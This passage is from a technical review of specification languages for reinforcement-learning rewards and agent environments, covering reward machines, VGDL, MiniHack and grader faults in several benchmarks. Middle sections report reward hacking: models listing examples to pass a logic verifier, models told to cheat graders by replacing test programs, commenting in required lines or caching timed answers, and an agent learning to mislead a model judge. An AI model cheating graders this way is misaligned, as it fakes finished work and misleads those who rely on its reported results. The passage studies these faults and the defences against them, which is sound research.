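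Even simple search finds such bugs quickly. When Ray's program drew answers from a fixed pool of templates, it needed at most two tries in 94 of 100 trials to find a wrong answer that the buggy arithmetic grader rewarded. A search that kept and modified high-scoring templates reached an average reward of 0.97, although the strict grader accepted only 15% of its answers.

### Unrequested changes in AppWorld and WorkArena

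In software tasks, an agent should make the requested change and leave everything else alone. Programmers call these two requirements the postcondition and the frame condition. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tested whether two widely used benchmarks check both. AppWorld simulates everyday apps such as payments and music, and WorkArena uses web forms from the business platform ServiceNow. Abrich took correct runs, edited them by hand, and compared each grader's verdict with separate evidence from the application's data.

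The graders handled missing and incorrect work well. They rejected 252 of 261 such runs, and the nine they accepted were harmless because the form's default value was already right. Every confirmed error involved an unrequested change. Abrich designed the edits after reading the graders' code, so this pattern partly reflects where Abrich looked. But a separate audit by Sun, which Abrich cites, also found that all ten harmful changes the graders missed were collateral.

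Abrich repeated the last write in 48 AppWorld tasks. In six of them, which came from two templates, this created an extra record but the tests still passed. One template asks the agent to request money from each coworker who has not paid for dinner. The tests match each new request to a coworker, so two identical requests count as one match. Adding a single check on the number of new records rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs.

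If a check passes a duplicate because its author forgot to test the count, that is an implementation error, and whether a restricted language would have prevented it depends more on the language's defaults than on its power. In a language where the author lists the expected changes and any other change is a failure, the duplicate fails automatically. In an equally restricted language where the author lists facts that must be true, the author can forget the count just as easily as in Python. However, the strict default can also reject correct results, since timestamps vary and some tasks have several acceptable outcomes.

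WorkArena has a script on the web page that sets a flag when the agent changes a field outside the task. But when the agent submits the form, a new page loads and the flag usually disappears. When the grader ran only once, after submission, it passed all 36 edited runs in which an extra field had a new value. When it ran after every field entry, it caught all 12 runs that filled the extra field first and all four that filled an extra drop-down last, but it still passed all eight that filled an extra text or reference field last.

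A formal version of the rule "fail if the flag is set" would not have helped here, because the rule was right but the flag was missing. The fault lies in the code that detects the event, as with the labelling errors in the previous section. A language that could only compare the saved record with the expected one would have avoided the error, because it needs no flag. Abrich's repair, which stored the flag outside the page, rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

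These faults could affect training, though nobody has shown that they do. Three published training methods use a set of tasks that includes the dinner template, and their formulas would reward the duplicate as much as the correct run. Separating the grader from the agent would not help, because the duplicate never touches the grader. In AppWorld's published test runs, 249 runs created a payment request and 29 of those repeated it, but all 29 runs failed. Abrich did not train an agent on either benchmark.

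### Models that list examples instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied logic tasks in which a model is given descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to state a short rule that separates them, such as "A train is eastbound if it has a red car." The verifier ran the model's rule on the examples and checked the labels. Instead of finding a pattern, some models listed which trains were eastbound, sometimes in a form that resembled a rule, and these answers passed the verifier.

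To detect such answers, Helff and colleagues gave the trains and cars new names and checked the answer again. Unlike a real rule, a list of names stops working after the renaming. They found 498 such answers, 458 of them in the harder half of the tasks. All came from models trained with reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, including the GPT-5 family, and the other models tested produced none. For GPT-5-mini, the count rose from 0 to 32 to 84 as they increased its reasoning effort.

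They also trained two copies of the same base model, one with each verifier. The copy trained on the original verifier increasingly earned rewards for answers that failed the renaming test, while the other copy earned almost no such rewards. This is the most direct evidence here that a fault in a grader changes what a model learns, though it comes from one type of task.

The original verifier correctly implemented the condition "the answer labels every example correctly", so this was a wrong rule, and an equivalence test against that condition would have passed. A weaker language for the answers would have blocked the behaviour. If answers could mention colours and shapes but not the names of individual trains or cars, a model could not have written such a list, and a simple syntax check could have enforced the restriction. A model might still describe each eastbound train by its full set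 of attributes, which would also survive the renaming, so the designers would need to limit answer length too. Someone would also have to foresee the problem before choosing the restriction.

### Languages too weak for the intended condition

A restricted language can also cause wrong rules. An author who cannot state the intended condition has to use a proxy, which may be easier to satisfy without doing the task. The keyword checks in ClawEnvKit's database task are an example. Abrich's repair, which requires exactly one payment request per coworker, would be impossible to write in a language that can only check that a record with certain values exists.

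In the A-B-C task, a designer whose specification language has no counters might settle for "visit C at least once after B". In the version where each visit to A has a one-half chance of producing B, the agent visits A more than once in half of episodes. An agent that always visits C only once would receive full reward for incomplete work in those episodes.

The designer can avoid this proxy by using a reward machine with 22 states, which counts up to ten visits to A exactly and ends the episode without a reward on an eleventh. It never rewards the wrong number of visits, and only about one episode in a thousand ends without a reward that the agent could have earned. The danger is greatest when the exact version is possible but tedious to write, since a hurried designer may use the proxy instead. None of the studies above measured how often this happens.

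### The missing experiment

The fair comparison of Python rewards and reward machines described earlier could also show whether weaker languages reduce harmful errors, if the experimenter counted wrongly rewarded behaviour under each language. Existing studies do only part of this. Czepa and colleagues compared languages but trained no agents. Helff and colleagues trained models, but their two verifiers differed in what they checked rather than in language. Abrich proposes a similar test for AppWorld that would train one agent on the original tests and another on the repaired ones, then count each agent's duplicate writes.

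A separate team would write a hidden reference grader for each task and settle unclear cases by hand. The experimenter would first test both sets of specifications on the same runs, some correct and others containing omissions, wrong values or unrequested changes. Agents would then train on each specification, because they may find faults that nobody thought to plant. The main result would be the share of rewarded episodes that the reference grader rejects. The experimenter should also count correct episodes that earn no reward, because otherwise a specification that rejects almost everything would appear to perform well.

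If 30% of the Python specifications and 20% of the restricted ones rewarded some wrong behaviour, such an experiment would need about 290 specifications in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Language models could easily write that many, though the results might not apply to human authors. The tasks should include some that the restricted language can express only awkwardly or not at all, because authors are most likely to turn to proxies in those cases.

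## Whether the rule carries over from rewards to whole environments

An environment specification covers much more than the grader, and for a language agent it also includes a written task. A single language for all of this would have to be powerful enough for the most demanding part, so the rule of least power is easier to follow if a team can choose a language for each part.

In *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) use "environment" only for the states, the actions and the transition function. The reward, the distribution of starting states, the discount factor and the time limit make up the "task". One maze can then support many tasks, such as finding the exit, patrolling the corridors or avoiding traps. Programmers write the maze's dynamics once, and other people may write hundreds of tasks for it.

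### The weakest sufficient language for each layer

| Layer | Often enough | What calls for more |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | A list of objects and their positions or contents, or random choices from such lists | Random layouts that must meet a condition, such as every key being within reach |
| Dynamics | Rules for what happens when two objects meet | Physical contact, or an operating system |
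| Tools | Names, argument types and permissions | The code that carries out each call |
| Task statement | A sentence template with slots | Requests with exceptions or deliberate ambiguity |
| Grader | Expected values for the final state, or a reward machine over logged events | Submitted programs and free text |

The dynamics are the hardest layer to restrict. An agent that repairs software can write a program and run it, so the dynamics of its sandbox include everything that program can do within the limits on time and memory. A language too weak to describe this would rule out the ability that the task tests. Physics simulators also need general computation, because at each step they must find the forces that stop solid objects from passing through each other, usually by repeating a numerical calculation until the error is small.

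A task built on such a simulator can still be very simple, like the short success scores in Gao and colleagues' robot tasks.

Users write to agents in ordinary English, so designers can't restrict the task statement much. But they can generate the statement and the grader's expected values from the same fields, so that a request for a meeting on Tuesday can't be paired with a grader that checks for Wednesday.

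Specifying the task in a weak language gives weaker guarantees when the environment's dynamics are unrestricted than when they are also specified in a weak language. A program can check whether the grader's conditions contradict each other, but it cannot generally work out whether any sequence of shell commands would satisfy them. Teams usually check this by running a reference solution.

### Arcade games in VGDL

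The Video Game Description Language (VGDL) restricts the dynamics too. *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016) compares it to HTML and explains that its designers meant it for classical arcade games, in which small images called sprites move and collide in two dimensions. According to Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *General Video Game AI*, a description has four parts:

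- the sprite set lists the kinds of object and how each one moves;
- the interaction set gives the effect of each kind of collision, including any change to the score;
- the termination set states when the player wins or loses;
- the mapping set assigns characters to sprites, so that an author can draw a level in a text file.

Jiwatode, Rosenhahn and Dockhorn (2026), in *Compiling VGDL into Causal Models*, show how much another program can extract from such a file. Their method translates each rule into an equation that gives a variable's next value in terms of its causes. In their example game, the goal survives each time step unless a live avatar overlaps it, and the player wins when no live goals remain. An agent could use these equations to work out what would have happened after a different move. The researchers have not yet tested whether this helps agents learn.

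Even a simple check can find a possible mistake. The four kinds of sprite form six pairs, and the example has collision rules for three of them: avatar and wall, goal and avatar, avatar and enemy. A program can list the other three so that the designer can decide whether each omission is deliberate. Walls and goals never move, so that pair needs no rule. But there is also no rule for an enemy that meets a wall, so the rules as written let the enemy walk through walls.

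Adding that rule raises the harder question of whether the avatar can ever win. In the example level, the avatar, the enemy and the goal stand in a row in a corridor one cell wide. If walls confine the enemy to this corridor, the answer may depend on whether two sprites that swap cells in one step collide. The game file does not settle this, because the engine's code defines what counts as a collision. Jiwatode and colleagues acknowledge that their model will be wrong wherever the engine departs from the description. As with labelling functions, some of the power has moved into code below the boundary, although here many games share that code.

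A finite description does not guarantee a feasible search either. Ten moving sprites on a grid of 100 cells have 10²⁰ possible arrangements.

VGDL made it much easier to produce and vary games. By 2018, the General Video Game AI (GVGAI) framework had 120 single-player and 60 two-player games. *Planning from video game descriptions* (2021) uses the framework to test automated planners. Other researchers edited existing games to mislead the agents that had entered GVGAI's planning competition, and the agents' rankings changed considerably.

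Separate level files also help expose overfitting. In the 2018 learning competition, a sample agent trained with deep Q-learning scored 61.5 on a level that closely resembled a training level, but −1 and 0.3 on two others.

Automatic generation had mixed results. Perez-Liebana and colleagues report that some generated games had lost their main challenge, for example because the enemy could not hurt the player. Such a game is still valid VGDL. A competition for programs that write rules received no entries in 2017.

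The framework defines which sprite types and collision effects a game may use, so adding a new one requires changing the engine. *Ludii as a Competition Platform* (2019) notes that developers extended the language significantly over the years and added a rudimentary physics engine in 2017. In 2018, the framework still had no 3D games, no games for more than two players, and no continuous actions, such as partly pressing a throttle.

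### MiniHack's level files and reward code

MiniHack, introduced in *MiniHack the Planet* (Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues, 2021), divides the layers differently. It is built on NetHack, a dungeon game with more than 580 types of monster and about 450 items. NetHack's engine, written in C, supplies the dynamics. A level file in NetHack's own description language fixes the starting state, and Python code sets the reward.

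The level language can express random choices compactly. One short example picks lava, water or ice, draws two winding rivers of it, places two random monsters and turns 5% of the floor into trees. Authors can also build levels through a Python interface, which produces a level file.

Samvelyan and colleagues used this to make tasks harder one feature at a time. They recreated a set of connected rooms from MiniGrid, a simpler collection of grid worlds, then added monsters, locked doors or lava. Their agents learned the plain two-room version but made no progress on the version with all three additions. In another experiment, a learning algorithm designed the levels by placing walls, lava, monsters and locked doors in a five-by-five room. The agent trained on these levels improved on larger, harder ones it had never seen.

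A NetHack level file cannot reproduce every MiniGrid task exactly. In NetHack, keys and doors have no colours, opening a door sometimes fails, and there is no counterpart to MiniGrid's randomly moving obstacles. A level file can only arrange what the engine provides, so exact copies would require new engine code.

The reward layer is close to a tiered language, although nobody calls it one. By default, the agent gets 1 for reaching the stairs and loses 0.01 for a move that takes no game time, such as walking into a wall. MiniHack's *Reward Function* documents four further levels:

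1. Authors can list built-in events, such as eating an apple for 1 point or wielding a dagger for 2.
2. They can require events in a fixed order, or combine groups of events with "and" and "or".
3. They can define a new kind of event in Python by writing one method that detects it and another that resets it between episodes.
4. They can supply any Python function that returns a number.

The A-B-C task would need one of the last two, because the built-in options include no counter. Requiring a reset method is sensible, since the faulty labelling code for that task lacked this step.

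NetHack's level language became more like a programming language. NetHackWiki's *des-file format* calls it "not a real programming language" because it has no flow control, but the same page documents conditional blocks, and Samvelyan and colleagues' examples use loops. In version 5.0.0, NetHack DevTeam (2026) replaced the level compiler with files that the game processes during play, written in Lua, a general-purpose scripting language. The release notes give no reason for the change, so it is weak evidence that the old language had become inadequate. New NetHack levels no longer come with the guarantees of a restricted format.

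### What the grader can touch

MiniHack's custom reward functions also have a lot of authority, the third sense of power described at the start. MiniHack passes them the environment object, along with the agent's action and the observations before and after it. Python would let them move a monster as well as compute a reward. An author who only lists built-in events cannot change the environment this way by mistake, so the weaker language limits authority too.

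A software agent can also interfere with the grader, because it may have altered any file the grader reads or any program the grader runs. If a grader runs its tests in the agent's workspace, the agent can delete a failing test or replace the test program with one that always reports success.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, tested whether language models could cheat the graders of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks. They told three models to get full marks without doing the work, and hid the graders' code from them. The models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. Another model judged which successes were cheating, and people who checked the first 49 of these tasks found no false positives.

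### Separating the grader from the workspace

Zeng and colleagues propose verifier separation as the first defence. Their software runs a reference solution in a disposable copy of the workspace and records which files change. It uses these changes and the file paths named in the tests to write an output specification, which lists the files the grader needs. After a real attempt, it copies only the listed files into a fresh sandbox, which the agent can never access, and grades them there.

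The initial list is deliberately broad and usually includes the whole working directory. A second procedure tightens it and repairs the grader. One model reads the grader's code and tries to cheat, another patches the weakness, and the cycle repeats up to 15 times. Each patch has to pass a review, and the patched grader has to accept stored correct solutions and let a fresh agent solve the task honestly.

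The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 succeeded when told to cheat on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, with three attempts per task. A weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, had made the repairs. In the middle columns, Claude Opus 5 received nothing extra, a list of published cheating methods, or the grader's code.

| Defence | Cheating, no extra help | Cheating, published methods | Cheating, grader's code | Honest attempts that pass |
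|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separation only | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Repairs only | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| Both | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Separation is very effective against the published methods, most of which replace a program that the grader uses. It does little against an attacker who can read the grader's code. When GPT-5.6-Sol could read the code, its success rate rose from 82.4% to 89.9% with separation. These attackers don't need to tamper with the grader if they can submit files that pass its checks without solving the task.

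Against an attacker with the code, separation alone lowers the success rate by 3 percentage points and repairs alone by 7, but together they lower it by 36. This makes sense, because an attacker needs only one way in. Even with both defences, Opus 5 cheated successfully at least once on 71.6% of the tasks.

These rates come from models that were told to cheat, so they don't measure how often an ordinary agent would cheat. Zeng and colleagues also did not train agents on the repaired tasks. Recorded model fees were only about $1.45 per task.

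Separation is weakest when the submission is a program. In one task, the agent had to fix a fault in Astropy, an astronomy library. The initial list of allowed files let through the agent's own tests, which replaced the real ones. A repair then limited the list to the file containing the fix, but an attacker used code in that file to disable the function that compared results. It took several more repairs before three new attacks by Opus 5 all failed.

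The benchmark KernelBench has to run submitted code because it measures how fast that code runs on a graphics processor. When the task was to average a large array, an attacker computed the answer once, stored it and returned it in the timed runs. The repair was to supply new input for every run. When Opus 5 had access to the grader's code, separation and repairs reduced its success rate across 53 KernelBench tasks only from 98.1% to 81.1%.

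### Gaia2's mixed verifier

Gaia2, a benchmark of 1,120 scenarios on a simulated smartphone, grades a record of the agent's actions instead of submitted files. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) wrote its twelve apps in Python and labelled each of their 101 tools "read" or "write". Each scenario adds a starting state and a graph of events, such as a friend's reply that arrives after the agent has sent an invitation. Annotators draw these graphs in an editor that rejects some mistakes, such as an event with no connection to the user's request. General-purpose code therefore defines how the environment behaves, while a much simpler notation specifies most of each task. A scenario file can still include arbitrary verification code.

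The verifier compares the agent's write actions with a minimal correct set:

1. It checks that the agent used the same write tools the same number of times.
2. It matches each correct action to one of the agent's. Values such as an email's identifier must be identical, while a model judge decides whether free text is equivalent.
3. It checks that the agent respected the order in the event graph and any time limits.

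Agents may read as much as they like. This makes the grader simple, but the grader also rejects some reasonable behaviour. For example, an agent fails if it sends the right message through a different messaging app, so the task statement has to make clear which app to use.

The mixed verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 attempts, compared with 72% for a model judge alone. The difference in false acceptances matters more for training. Failures made up 47% of the attempts that the judge alone accepted, but only 1% of those that the mixed verifier accepted. When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the verifier as a training reward, the agent learned to mislead the model judge with its messages, and it kept doing so until they added a check on style.

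### Limits on access compared with limits on language

Limiting what a grader can access prevents faults that a restricted language cannot. Suppose a task file can only name a test suite that must pass. The file is easy to analyse, but the analysis is worthless if the agent can replace the program that runs the tests. Separating the grader from the agent solves this without changing what task authors can express, and in Zeng and colleagues' experiments it hardly affected honest attempts.

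A restricted grading language helps with faults that remain even when the grader runs in a separate sandbox. One task in Zeng and colleagues' audit required the agent to make a system service wait for a disk. The grader searched the settings file for the required line, and an agent added that line as a comment, which has no effect. A grader in a separate sandbox would read the same file and accept the same comment. If the grading language had allowed only comparisons between parsed settings, with comments removed, the agent would have failed. ClawEnvKit's validator can also detect that a grader both requires and forbids the same action, which separation cannot do.

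Limiting the language graders are written in and limiting what agents can access have not been tested in comparable ways. Zeng and colleagues' repaired graders are still ordinary code, so their results measure the value of better checks rather than of a weaker language. For software agents, though, the case for limiting access is currently stronger, because limiting access has measured benefits and works with existing graders.

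Designers can combine both by restricting the language of the submission. Zeng and colleagues' output specification lists which files may pass to the grader but not what they may contain. If the answer to a task is a number or a table, a stricter schema could admit only that, and the grader would never have to run anything the agent wrote. Gaia2 already comes close to this with its exact fields. Its judge was vulnerable because the record could include free text, so limiting access would not have removed the fault.

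A strict schema can also reject good work. In a task that asked for an image classifier, one repair narrowed the list of files to the expected outputs. All 11 stored solutions still passed, but a fresh agent sensibly put part of its program in another file, and its correct solution failed because that file wasn't on the list.

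## What it costs when a task outgrows its language

A task outgrows its language when it starts to need a distinction that the language cannot express, or can express only in an unacceptably large specification. Cutler described this problem at Chevron, where growing projects ended in obscure constructions or a rewrite. How much the specification grows depends largely on what it has to track. A weak language can often approximate counting with a small specification, but tracking the order of many moves takes a far larger one.

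### The counting task in three languages

In the A-B-C task, the agent must visit C as often as it visited A before B appeared. A reward machine can handle this up to some maximum N. It needs 2N + 2 states: N + 1 to count the visits to A from 0 to N, N to count the remaining visits to C, and one terminal state. If the agent visits A more than N times, the machine ends the episode without a reward.

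With a one-half chance that B appears after each visit to A, the share of episodes beyond the limit is 2⁻ᴺ.

| Limit N | States | Episodes beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 1 in 32 |
| 10 | 22 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 20 | 42 | About 1 in a million |

Two extra states halve the number of lost episodes, but only because long episodes are rare here. If B appeared with probability 1/20 after each visit, the machine would have to count to 135, which takes 272 states, to lose fewer than one episode in a thousand. If every number of visits from 1 to 100 were equally likely, even a machine that could count to 99 would lose one episode in a hundred.

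Bester and colleagues' counting automaton needs only one counter and two non-terminal states, whatever the number of visits. A pushdown reward machine does the same with a stack. It adds a token for each visit to A and removes one for each visit to C, and a marker at the bottom shows when the tokens have run out. Varricchione and colleagues give a general translation from one-counter automata to pushdown machines. The translated machine can add m tokens in one transition, but it needs m helper states to subtract m because it can remove only one symbol at a time.

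The shorter specification does not by itself make the task easier to learn. If the policy reads the counter, the agent still has to learn what to do at each value. With a limit of ten visits, the counter can take 11 values before B and 10 after it, which gives 21 situations, as many as the finite machine has non-terminal states.

Varricchione and colleagues' experiments on this task are consistent with that. They trained two agents with a stack and two with a counting automaton. The agent that saw the whole stack and the agent that used ordinary Q-learning with the counter performed similarly, improving only towards the end of training. The two successful agents each had an advantage, in that one saw only the top of the stack and the other used counterfactual experiences to learn about many counter values from each step.

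Finite machines grow faster when a task needs two counts. In an office task that Bester and colleagues designed, the agent collects a random amount of mail, makes one coffee for each recipient and delivers everything. Their automaton has three non-terminal states and two counters. A reward machine needs a separate state for each combination of stage and counter values, so it may need up to 3(N + 1)² states for N items of mail, or 363 for ten items and 1,323 for twenty. Bester and colleagues needed complex algorithms to generate their reward machines, which they describe as difficult to specify and verify.

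Their comparison of learning speed is less convincing. In a related counting task, they trained one counting automaton for all values of N but a separate reward machine for each value. A single reward machine that counts up to a fixed limit could have covered every value they tested, so the experiment overstates how much a designer loses by staying with finite machines.

### Retracing a route

The maze task requires the agent to find a treasure and return by the same route. Suppose the route has ten moves, each up, down, left or right. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible routes, and a reward machine needs a different state for each one. If two routes led to the same state, the machine would accept the same way back for both, and that way back would be wrong for at least one of them. An extra move multiplies the number of routes by four, whereas an extra visit to A adds two states.

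The pushdown reward machine for this task has four states for routes of any length. Its stack can still hold any of those sequences, so a policy that depends on the whole stack is no smaller. A policy that depends only on the top symbol has five possible stack inputs for each machine state.

Varricchione and colleagues prove how these numbers grow in general. Let n be the maximum episode length, g the number of stack symbols, and m the most symbols one transition can add. Let e be the largest number of symbol-adding transitions the machine can make in a row without reading an event. The stack then holds at most L = nm(e + 1) symbols.

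| What the policy sees | Possible contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whole stack, two or more symbols | Up to 1 + g + … + gᴸ | 1,398,101 for up to ten moves in the maze |
| Whole stack, one symbol | Up to L + 1 | 11 for up to ten visits to A |
| Top k symbols | Up to 1 + g + … + gᵏ | 5 in the maze if k = 1, and 21 if k = 2 |
| All counters of a counting automaton | At least proportional to 2ⁿ for some tasks | Sequences that the agent must reverse |

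The third row does not depend on n, so a policy that sees only the top symbols stays the same size as episodes get longer. The last row follows from the same argument as for finite machines. The automaton must reach a different combination of state and counter values for each sequence it may have to reverse.

Varricchione and colleagues tested four agents in mazes of three sizes. The table shows which agents learned the task.

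| Agent | 5×5 | 10×10 | 20×20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack, policy sees the top symbol | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stack, policy sees everything | Yes | No | No |
| Counting automaton, Q-learning | Yes | No | No |
| Counting automaton, counterfactual experiences | No | No | No |

The counting automaton stored the route as a number in base 4. A move to the right at step 10 added 3 × 4¹⁰, or about 3.1 million, which the automaton had to build up by repeatedly adding 4. Episodes were limited in real time as well as steps, and Varricchione and colleagues believe the additions used up the time in the larger mazes. A different encoding could not avoid the problem altogether, because each transition changes a counter by at most a fixed amount, and a fixed number of counters therefore needs exponentially many transitions to represent exponentially many routes. Counterfactual experiences added to the work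 because the algorithm also updated its estimates for all the other counter values.

The agent that saw the whole stack also failed in the two larger mazes, although it had the same pushdown reward machine as the successful agent. The gain therefore came partly from the language and partly from limiting what the policy sees. A designer could also give the policy a partial view of a counter, such as the last digit of the route number, but the experiments did not test this.

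In a harder version, the agent had to fetch several treasures and retrace its route each time. The stack agent that saw the top symbol succeeded in both mazes, and the one that saw the whole stack failed in both.

A narrow view of the stack can also hurt performance. In another test, there were one to five paint stains, the stack held one symbol for each, and the agent had to request the right amount of soap. Agents that could see more symbols did better, and only the agent that could see all five reached the best possible score. In a delivery task with eight stops, an agent that could see the top two symbols learned faster than one that could see only the top symbol. Varricchione and colleagues think it used the second symbol to plan ahead.

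The test described earlier for whether a limited view is enough can be too strict, because it requires all situations with the same visible symbols to have the same value. With a discount factor below 1, a longer way back is worth less, so the maze task fails the test even though the top symbol always shows the right move.

### What a team has to redo

When a team moves to a stronger language, it can usually keep the old specification. Bester and colleagues prove that a counting automaton can emulate any reward machine using the same number of states and transitions. The team then only has to write the new part of the rule, which is the smaller part of the work of switching.

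Some automatic checks no longer work. Inclusion becomes undecidable with one counter or a stack (see the earlier table). Equivalence remains practical to check with one counter, but not reliably with a stack. *Equivalence of Deterministic One-Counter Automata is NL-complete* (Böhm, Göller and Jančar, 2013) proves that if two deterministic one-counter automata differ, they differ on some sequence whose length is polynomial in their size.

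The learning algorithm may also need replacing. Krug and Neider had to write new algorithms for their symbolic machines because existing ones did not support such machines. Bester and colleagues had to adapt the counterfactual method, which now makes a correction for each combination of machine state and counter values. If episodes last 100 steps and each step adds at most 1 to a counter, that is up to 200 corrections per step for two states and one counter, and up to 30,000 for three states and two counters. Bester and colleagues suggest reducing the work by considering only counter values that have already occurred. Varricchione and colleagues leave a counterfactual method for pushdown reward machines to future research, so a team that relies on this method would lose it by moving to a stack.

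How much of the trained policy the agent keeps depends on how the specification changed. Krug and Neider's method for inferring machines resets everything the agent has learned whenever the machine changes. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* describes a way to keep some of it. The algorithm looks for pairs of states, one in the old machine and one in the new, that give the same rewards for everything that could happen next, and copies the agent's value estimates from the old state to the new one.

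Suppose a designer raises the limit in the A-B-C machine from ten visits to eleven. The ten states that count the remaining visits to C behave as before, so their estimates carry over. An eleventh visit to A now leads to a different result, so the method would discard the estimates for the eleven states that count visits to A, although those estimates are almost right.

Some policies need little retraining when a task only becomes longer. Varricchione and colleagues trained agents to make four deliveries and tested them on eight. Some agents divided the task into subtasks and used a separate policy for each, which saw only the top of the stack. These agents eventually completed the longer version consistently.

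Changing the rule also means that old results can't be compared directly with new ones. Suppose the old specification used the earlier proxy, "visit C at least once after B". The success rate of an agent that always visits C once would fall from 100% to 50% under the exact rule, although its behaviour had not changed. To compare the two periods, the team has to score recordings of old episodes with the new specification or run the old policies again.

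### Why moving down is harder than moving up

A finite-state machine is a pushdown machine that doesn't use its stack, and an ordinary program can run either. Converting a specification to a weaker language means finding out whether an equivalent exists in that language and then building it.

Böhm and colleagues state that deciding whether a finite machine could replace a deterministic one-counter automaton is NL-complete, so an efficient procedure exists. But the finite machine may be far too large, as a variant of their example shows. The agent visits A some number of times and then receives one of n signals. Signal i calls for a check of whether the number of visits is divisible by the i-th prime.

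With the first five primes, a finite machine must track the remainders for 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 at once, which takes 2,310 states before the signal arrives. A one-counter automaton stores the number of visits until the signal arrives, then counts down in a loop with as many states as the prime in question, so the five loops need 28 states in total. With the first ten primes, the loops need 129 states and the finite machine needs about 6.5 billion.

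An algorithm can decide whether a finite machine could replace a given deterministic pushdown machine, with the doubly exponential bound mentioned earlier. No algorithm can decide this in general for specifications written as arbitrary context-free grammars, which a deterministic pushdown machine cannot always follow. Salomaa, Salomaa and Smith (2023), in *Descriptional Complexity of Finite Automata*, recount a 1971 result that even when a finite machine could replace the grammar, no computable function of the grammar's size limits how large that machine has to be.

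The question is also undecidable for ordinary programs if episodes can be arbitrarily long. The proof adapts the earlier reward function that runs an arbitrary program P for n steps at step n. The new version gives 0 reward until P has finished, then applies the A-B-C rule to whatever follows. If P never finishes, the reward is always 0, and a one-state machine reproduces it. If P finishes, the reward requires unlimited counting, which no finite machine can do. A procedure that distinguished these cases would solve the halting problem.

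This asymmetry is an argument for starting with the weaker language. If that language proves too weak, the team can keep its specification and add to it, whereas a team that starts with a more powerful language than it needs may have to work out by hand what its programs do before it can simplify them.

### When a translation stays small

Even when a weaker language can express a rule, the translation may be too long to use. *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* (Nebel, 2011) develops a way to rank planning languages by how concisely they express problems and plans. It uses conciseness because deciding whether a plan exists has the same computational complexity in every language it compares.

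A compilation scheme, in Nebel's sense, translates the available actions from one language to another without seeing the particular starting state and goal. It has to meet three conditions:

- The translated problem has a plan exactly when the original has one.
- The scheme translates the starting state and the goal fact by fact.
- The translation is at most polynomially larger than the original.

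The translation may take any amount of time to compute, so a proof that no scheme exists rules out even very slow translators. Nebel then asks how much longer the plans become. If the original plan has d steps, the new one may have at most d + k steps (exact preservation), at most cd + k (linear), or at most some polynomial in d and the size of the problem.

Moving a problem to a more expressive language in the family always preserves plan length exactly, because the problem needs no change. The difficulty of moving it to a less expressive language depends on which feature has to be removed. Conditions that require a fact to be false are easy to remove from a basic planning language by adding a second fact that means the opposite of the first. Effects that occur only in some circumstances are harder to remove. Nebel proved that no scheme can remove them if plans may grow only linearly, but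 one can if polynomial growth is allowed.

In one of Nebel's translations, plans grow by a factor of up to 3 + 2m, where m is the largest number of conditional effects in any action. A 20-step plan whose actions have up to ten such effects could grow to 460 steps. Nebel remarked that planners of the time could only handle plans of far fewer than 100 steps, so a translation that lengthened plans this much seemed of little practical interest. An earlier translation kept plans short but produced exponentially many actions.

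Nebel also drew a practical conclusion for people who maintain planners. If a translation is quick to compute and lengthens plans at most linearly, they can easily add a language feature by translating it away. If the best translation lengthens plans polynomially, the planner probably needs a significant extension. If no translation can keep the growth polynomial, adding the feature is likely to be a serious problem.

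Reward designers can ask a similar question before they move to another tier. A counter with a limit of B expands into a reward machine at most B + 1 times as large, so software can translate the counter into a reward machine when B is 10 or 20. But changing "10" to "1000000" adds only five characters to the file and multiplies the size of the finite machine by about 90,000. For a stack, even a small limit produces a very large machine, as the million routes of ten moves show. Software written for reward machines can therefore accept small counters through translation, but it needs direct support for stacks.

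### Migrations in industry

There seems to be no published account of how much work it took a team to move its rewards from one language to another. NetHack's move to Lua, described earlier, is a related case, but the release notes do not include this information. Companies that write rules for other purposes have published more about this.

Facebook's system Sigma checks every interaction on the site, such as a post or a "like", against a set of rules for detecting spam and other abuse. Engineers originally wrote these rules in FXL, a language the company had designed for the purpose. Facebook's *Fighting spam with Haskell* explains why they replaced FXL with Haskell, a general-purpose language. FXL had no modules and no way for users to define their own data types, which made large sets of rules hard to organise, and its interpreter was slow.

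Before the switch, the engineers had patched the problem by writing anything performance-critical in C++ and building it into Sigma. Changes to that code took longer to release. The redesign took two years. The team had to build or adapt several things that had little to do with translating rules:

- a framework that fetches data from other systems in parallel without explicit instructions from the rule's author;
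- a way to load new rules into a running process;
- limits on how much memory a request may allocate;
- an interactive environment for testing rules on real data.

They also fixed a bug in Haskell's memory management that had been crashing Sigma every few hours. The new system handled 20–30% more requests on the same hardware. *Fighting Spam with Haskell*, a 2015 SPLASH talk abstract, describes the migration as long and complex and mentions hundreds of thousands of lines of Haskell and dozens of engineers.

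FXL's problems were mainly organisation and speed, and Facebook does not mention any rule that FXL could not express. The engineers chose a more expressive language, though not the most permissive one available, and kept the rules' authority small. Haskell's type system and its strict control of side effects kept rules from accidentally interfering with each other, and the memory limits stopped a single request from slowing down the rest.

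A stronger language can also become a burden. HashiCorp's Terraform sets up cloud servers from files written in HCL, a restricted configuration language. The Cloud Development Kit for Terraform let teams write these configurations in general-purpose languages instead. HashiCorp stopped supporting the kit on 10 December 2025, according to its *Deprecation announcement*.

The technology consultancy Thoughtworks reports in *CDK Terrain* (2026) that a community version now lets teams keep their existing code instead of having to move to HCL or to Pulumi, a competing tool. Thoughtworks also warns that depending on volunteers to maintain abandoned software is risky. Teams that had stayed with HCL did not face this choice.

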